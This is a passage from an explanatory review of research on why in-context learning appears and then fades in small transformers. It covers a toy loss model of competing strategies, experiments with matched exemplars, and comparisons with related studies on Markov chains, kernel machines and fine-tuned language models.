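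The other explanation was that a random network might happen to start with a nearly complete ICL circuit, which training would find first and later discard. In the main run, three first-layer heads supplied the previous-token information, and removing them near the peak of ICL reduced accuracy on the ICL test to chance. The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those three heads switched off throughout. ICL still emerged, though slightly later, and faded a little more slowly. Other heads must have supplied the information instead, so ICL did not depend on lucky starting weights in those three.

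### Sensitivity to architecture

The two-layer result required learned absolute positional embeddings, which give each position in the input its own trained vector. ICL did not emerge with fixed sinusoidal vectors, or with rotary embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Singh and colleagues suspect that these alternatives make previous-token heads harder to learn. Larger networks do not need learned embeddings, since the 12-layer ones of 2022 and 2023 developed ICL with sinusoidal vectors. Even the two-layer network of 2024 formed induction heads with RoPE, though on a much smaller task that only ICL could solve.

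Independent experiments support the suspicion about previous-token heads. Huang, Roth and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with several components of current language models on a similar labelling task in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026). Replacing absolute embeddings with RoPE lowered ICL accuracy and made strong previous-token heads harder to form. The effect was greatest on simple data, and sufficiently complex data could offset it. RoPE, which many large language models use, therefore seems to make ICL harder to obtain but not impossible.

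Huang and colleagues also found that adding layers, and especially heads, made the networks favour memorising unless the data became more complex too. This makes it harder to extrapolate from a two-layer network to a much bigger one.

When Singh and colleagues added MLP layers to the two-layer network, the results were similar in the main setting of 12,800 classes and 20 exemplars. With five exemplars per class, however, ICL faded and later returned. With few classes and few exemplars, pure IWL became much stronger than in the attention-only network, as one would expect if MLPs store memorised facts. The researchers could not say which strategy such small networks with MLPs would end up using, and they limited their main analysis to attention-only networks.

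## From a toy model to in-context learning that lasts

Singh and colleagues condensed their explanation into a small mathematical model, which shows how ICL can rise and fall when it shares one part of a network with another strategy and competes with it for another part. They then used the model to find training data on which ICL does not fade.

### Four vectors for two strategies

The model extends the three-vector model of 2024, in which a circuit works only once all its parts are in place. It has four vectors and the loss

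*L* = (*E*<sub>ICL</sub> + μ<sub>1</sub>) × *E*<sub>CIWL</sub> + α‖**a** ⊗ **d**‖².

*E*<sub>ICL</sub> is the squared distance between the product **a** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c** and its target, and *E*<sub>CIWL</sub> is the squared distance between **d** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c** and its target. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Both products contain **b** and **c**, which represent the second layer that ICL and CIWL share. Vector **a** represents the first layer's contribution to ICL, and **d** represents its contribution to CIWL.

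The loss multiplies the two errors because the network needs only one working strategy to answer a training sequence. The constant μ<sub>1</sub> is an error that ICL cannot remove, so only CIWL can bring the loss to zero. The last term, which grows when **a** and **d** are both large, represents the competition over the first layer, and α sets its strength.

Singh and colleagues set μ<sub>1</sub> and α to 0.1 and gave **a**, **b** and **c** 20 entries each. They gave **d** 160 entries, because longer vectors take longer to learn in this model and CIWL is the slower strategy in the transformer. From random starting values, gradient descent first reduced the ICL error sharply. Then **d** formed, **a** shrank back to zero and the ICL error rose again. Runs from twelve random starts followed broadly the same course, except that in some the vectors never left the initial plateau, probably because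 of a saddle like the one in the three-vector model.

The rise and fall of ICL in the toy model is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had made CIWL slow, given it the lower final loss and made it compete with ICL. The result shows that these conditions are enough to produce the pattern, but not that they cause it in a transformer.

### The same model with single numbers

A simplification that is not in the paper makes the mechanism easier to follow. Hold *b* and *c* at 1, replace the other two vectors with single numbers, and set every target to 1. The loss is then

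*L* = ((1 − *a*)² + μ<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *d*)² + α*a*²*d*².

When ICL has fully formed and CIWL has not started, *a* = 1 and *d* = 0. The loss is μ<sub>1</sub>, or 0.1, and its slope with respect to *d* is −2μ<sub>1</sub>, or −0.2, so gradient descent increases *d*. The slope with respect to *a* is 2α*d*², which is zero at first but becomes positive as *d* grows, so *a* starts to fall. As *a* falls, some of the ICL error returns. Because this error multiplies the CIWL error, increasing *d* further now reduces the loss more. With both constants at 0.1, there is no stationary point along the way, and gradient descent continues to *a* = 0 and *d* = 1, where the loss is zero.

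If μ<sub>1</sub> = 0, the loss is zero at *a* = 1 and *d* = 0, and both slopes vanish. Gradient descent would remove any small amount of *d*, which would only add to the competition term, so ICL stays. The opposite point, *a* = 0 and *d* = 1, also has zero loss, so whichever strategy forms first persists. If α = 0 and μ<sub>1</sub> is positive, *d* grows to 1 without changing *a*, and the network keeps both strategies. ICL fades only if CIWL is better in the end and the two cannot coexist.

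Whether ICL disappears also depends on how much better CIWL is. With α at 0.1, ICL disappears in this version only if μ<sub>1</sub> is above about 0.076. Below that, the two numbers settle where *a* is still near 0.9 or higher. This threshold depends on holding *b* and *c* fixed, so it should not carry over to the full model. Still, it suggests that ICL may last even if it is not quite as good as CIWL.

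In the full model, CIWL briefly got worse after about 5,000 steps, when ICL was nearly complete, before it recovered and took over. Singh and colleagues then went back to the transformer and found a similar dip in its performance on the CIWL test. They do not fully understand the dip, but suspect that the competition term forces CIWL back while ICL forms. The single-number version is consistent with this, because while *a* is 1, any *d* above 0.5 falls. The dip is better evidence for the model than the fading is, because the model was not designed to reproduce the dip.

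### Making ICL as good as its rival

When Singh and colleagues ran the full model with μ<sub>1</sub> = 0, ICL formed first and stayed. This gave them a way to approach Chan and colleagues' 2022 question of which data favour ICL without requiring it. ICL was already the faster strategy on their bursty data, so they still had to make it as good as CIWL in the long run.

They looked for ICL's handicap by comparing what each strategy has to match. CIWL matches the query to a label that never changes, while ICL matches it to an exemplar in the input, usually a different person's drawing of the same character. So they made the relevant exemplar in each sequence an exact copy of the query. Each class still had 20 exemplars across the training data, which left CIWL's task unchanged.

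In the two-layer network, ICL then persisted, and the Flip score rose to 100 per cent and stayed there. The researchers repeated the experiment on the 12-layer transformers from the 2023 paper, making all three relevant exemplars identical to the query, and ICL showed no sign of declining. This second result is less conclusive because ICL fades much more slowly in the larger network and had not fully faded in the comparison run with ordinary data either.

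The experiment confirms the model's prediction but does not isolate the effect of μ<sub>1</sub>. Identical drawings probably make ICL both easier to learn and more accurate in the end, and a bigger head start could also help it last. To separate the two effects, one could train on ordinary data until ICL peaks and only then switch to identical drawings. If final accuracy determines whether ICL lasts, it should still last after the switch.

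The finding also refines Chan and colleagues' result that varied drawings favour ICL. In the new data, drawings vary from one sequence to the next but match within a sequence. Variation across sequences makes memorising harder, and the exact match within each sequence keeps the variation from making ICL harder too.

### What other explanations share with this one

Several groups have studied transience on a different kind of task, where a fixed number of hidden rules generates all the training data. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), the rules are Markov chains, random sequences in which the current symbol sets the probabilities of the next. A network can estimate those probabilities from its input sequence, which also works for chains it has never seen. Or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence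 and use the probabilities stored in its weights. Like CIWL, the second strategy depends on both the input and the weights.

With 64 training chains, a two-layer transformer suddenly began estimating probabilities from the input, then after about 1,000 steps slowly shifted to recognising chains. Park and colleagues attribute the shift to recognition's lower loss on the training chains. To test this, they modelled the network's predictions as a weighted mixture of four simple algorithms, fitting the weights only on sequences from training chains. The mixture correctly predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

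Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn this into a formula. They treat the network as weighing two strategies, and write the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising as

η = γ*N*<sup>*s*</sup>Δ*L* − Δ*C*,

where *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the loss of memorising is, Δ*C* is how much more complex memorising is, and γ and *s* are constants, with *s* below 1. Early on, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The first term keeps growing, so memorising eventually wins. More training rules make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so the time until ICL fades should grow faster than the number of rules. It did so in their tests, although the last two measured times departed from the predicted curve. With only three fitted constants, the formula closely tracked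 the behaviour of transformers on three different tasks.

The loss advantage Δ*L* plays the same role as μ<sub>1</sub>. As Δ*L* approaches zero, the predicted time until ICL fades approaches infinity. Wurgaft et al. and Park et al. would therefore also expect ICL to last when exemplars match exactly. The matched-exemplar experiment supports the claim that ICL fades because a rival strategy has a lower final loss, but it cannot show that the two strategies share a circuit.

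Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, add that a network may be unable to memorise at all. They again used Markov chains and a two-layer transformer, and found two thresholds:

- Below about 94 chains, memorising developed first and ICL did not appear.
- Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, ICL appeared and later faded.
- Above roughly 7,000, they expect ICL to last, because the network cannot store and retrieve so many chains well enough to beat it.

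The first threshold reflects a race between forming the ICL circuit and memorising the chains, much like the "fast" condition in the 2025 paper. Slowing the formation of the circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the network memorise by telling it which chain it was seeing raised it tenfold. Near the threshold, some networks formed an induction head and others never did, even though they differed only in their starting weights. The evidence for the second threshold is less direct, because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how quickly the time until fading grew. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains memorised gave about 5,000.

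### Where the explanations part

The explanations differ most on why ICL appears. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that it appears because it is simpler than the rival strategy, and Gibson and colleagues because the model learns it sooner. Singh and colleagues agree that ICL must be learned quickly, but argue that the rival also helps to build it. Removing the rival would test these explanations. If the rival helps, ICL should be harder to learn without it, whereas if the rival only competes, ICL should appear at least as easily as before.

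The results differ between the two kinds of task. With characters, ICL got stuck on the plateau when CIWL could not work. With Markov chains, the time until ICL appeared did not depend on the number of chains once there were more than about 94. Gibson and colleagues also trained a simplified transformer on new chains every time, so that there was nothing to memorise, and it still formed an induction head. They traced this to weak regularities in the data that push both attention layers towards forming an induction head from the start. These regularities may be too weak in the character task, which would explain why CIWL's help matters there.

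The change inside the network also differs. In the character task, it happens almost entirely in the first layer. In the Markov networks, the first layer keeps attending to the previous symbol, while the second switches from finding matches to averaging over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues inferred this from attention patterns and by tracing which connections mattered. Exchanging layers between checkpoints, as Singh and colleagues did, would test it directly. If the inference holds, two strategies can share either layer, depending on the task.

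Another useful test would vary the network's width. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before ICL appeared, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider MLPs increased memorising. But in the 2023 experiments, wider networks lost ICL more slowly. Extra width may both make memorising easier and reduce competition between the strategies. Widening the MLPs and the residual stream separately, on the same task, would show which effect is stronger.

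In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026), Turnbull and Simon questioned whether circuits are needed to explain transience. They studied kernel machines, which combine fixed features of the input and cannot develop circuits. The task was linear regression, in which the machine sees several points that follow a hidden linear rule and predicts the value at a new point. With more data, the machines learned increasingly complicated parts of the memorising solution, so on this view ICL is an incomplete version of that solution. The machines first predicted from the average of the training rules, then learned a fairly simple term that works for any rule, and finally added terms that pull predictions towards the training rules.

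The theory implies that memorising depends on how far the set of rules departs from a bell-shaped distribution. Turnbull and Simon then tested this on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 rules. Reducing one such departure, the kurtosis, delayed memorising, and when they removed it entirely, the network kept generalising throughout training. The number of rules cannot explain the difference, since it was the same each time. Their results cover only linear regression, where memorising and generalising overlap in an unusually simple way, but they establish that ICL can rise and fall without any competition between circuits.

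### Fading in a single attention layer

In an appendix to *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), who also co-wrote the 2025 coopetition paper, report transient ICL in a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP. The coopetition mechanism cannot explain this case because the network has no second attention layer to share. Each token contains both an input and its label, so the network can compare the query with an earlier input and copy the label in one step, without a previous-token head. The one-layer network in the coopetition paper never developed ICL because its exemplars and labels were separate tokens.

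The task was to assign points on a sphere to one of five classes. Each sequence used one of *m* fixed ways of dividing the sphere, and the ICL test used new divisions. With *m* = 2, the network seemed to memorise immediately. With 4, 8 or 16, ICL appeared and then slowly faded. In the run with 16, accuracy on the training divisions kept improving as ICL faded. With 512 or 2,048, ICL was more persistent. At the peak of ICL, but not by the end of training, the attention weights resembled a solution that Dragutinović and colleagues had worked out mathematically, in which the query attends to nearby points and copies their labels.

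Transience therefore does not require a shared second attention layer. The two strategies might still share the single attention layer, for instance if memorising also begins by comparing the query with the examples, but Dragutinović and colleagues did not test this. Together with the Markov and kernel results, their experiment suggests treating the 2025 explanation as two separate claims. The first, that ICL fades because a slower strategy with a lower loss displaces a faster one, fits every case. The second is that cooperation between the strategies gets ICL started where it is hard to learn alone, and so far the evidence for this comes from one task.

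### Learning or copying

Exact matches kept ICL from fading, but a network trained on them might learn something less useful than ICL, such as copying any label in the context. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on translation, database queries and command parsing, and varied how closely the solved examples in the prompt resembled the new problem. Each translation prompt contained up to five examples.

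Models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples gradually lost the ability to use a closely related example, and when given one, they performed worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. This fits the "useful" condition, because random examples rarely help. Models fine-tuned with the most similar examples available kept their ICL but learned less in their weights, and in most settings they were weaker on problems that had no close match.

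To test for copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the new sentence among the examples, then shuffled the translations so that each was paired with the wrong sentence. A model that matches and copies should give the translation paired with the paraphrase. The copying score measured how closely the output resembled any of the other translations. Models trained on similar examples scored highest.

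This score mixes blind copying with what CIWL does. One of the other translations is the correct one, now attached to an unrelated sentence, and a model that picks it because it fits the query is behaving like CIWL. The higher score may therefore partly reflect a hybrid strategy like the one in the small transformers. Malu and colleagues describe the shuffled prompts as a stress test, not a measure of ordinary use, though they also give an example of blind copying from a normal prompt.

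To remedy this, they mixed the contexts. Some prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one related example among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the new problem to some prompts. Models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity and kept both ICL and IWL without the extra copying.

The 2025 paper's matched exemplars already provide part of this contrast. Every sequence has a second exemplar with a different label, so a network that copied blindly would score 50 per cent on the Flip test, not 100. The network had therefore learned to use the exemplars to choose the label. But it may only have learned to find an identical image, not to recognise that two different drawings show the same character. Testing the same network on different drawings would show which it had learned. The data also lack sequences with no match. In the fine-tuned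 models, such sequences helped to preserve what the models had stored in their weights.
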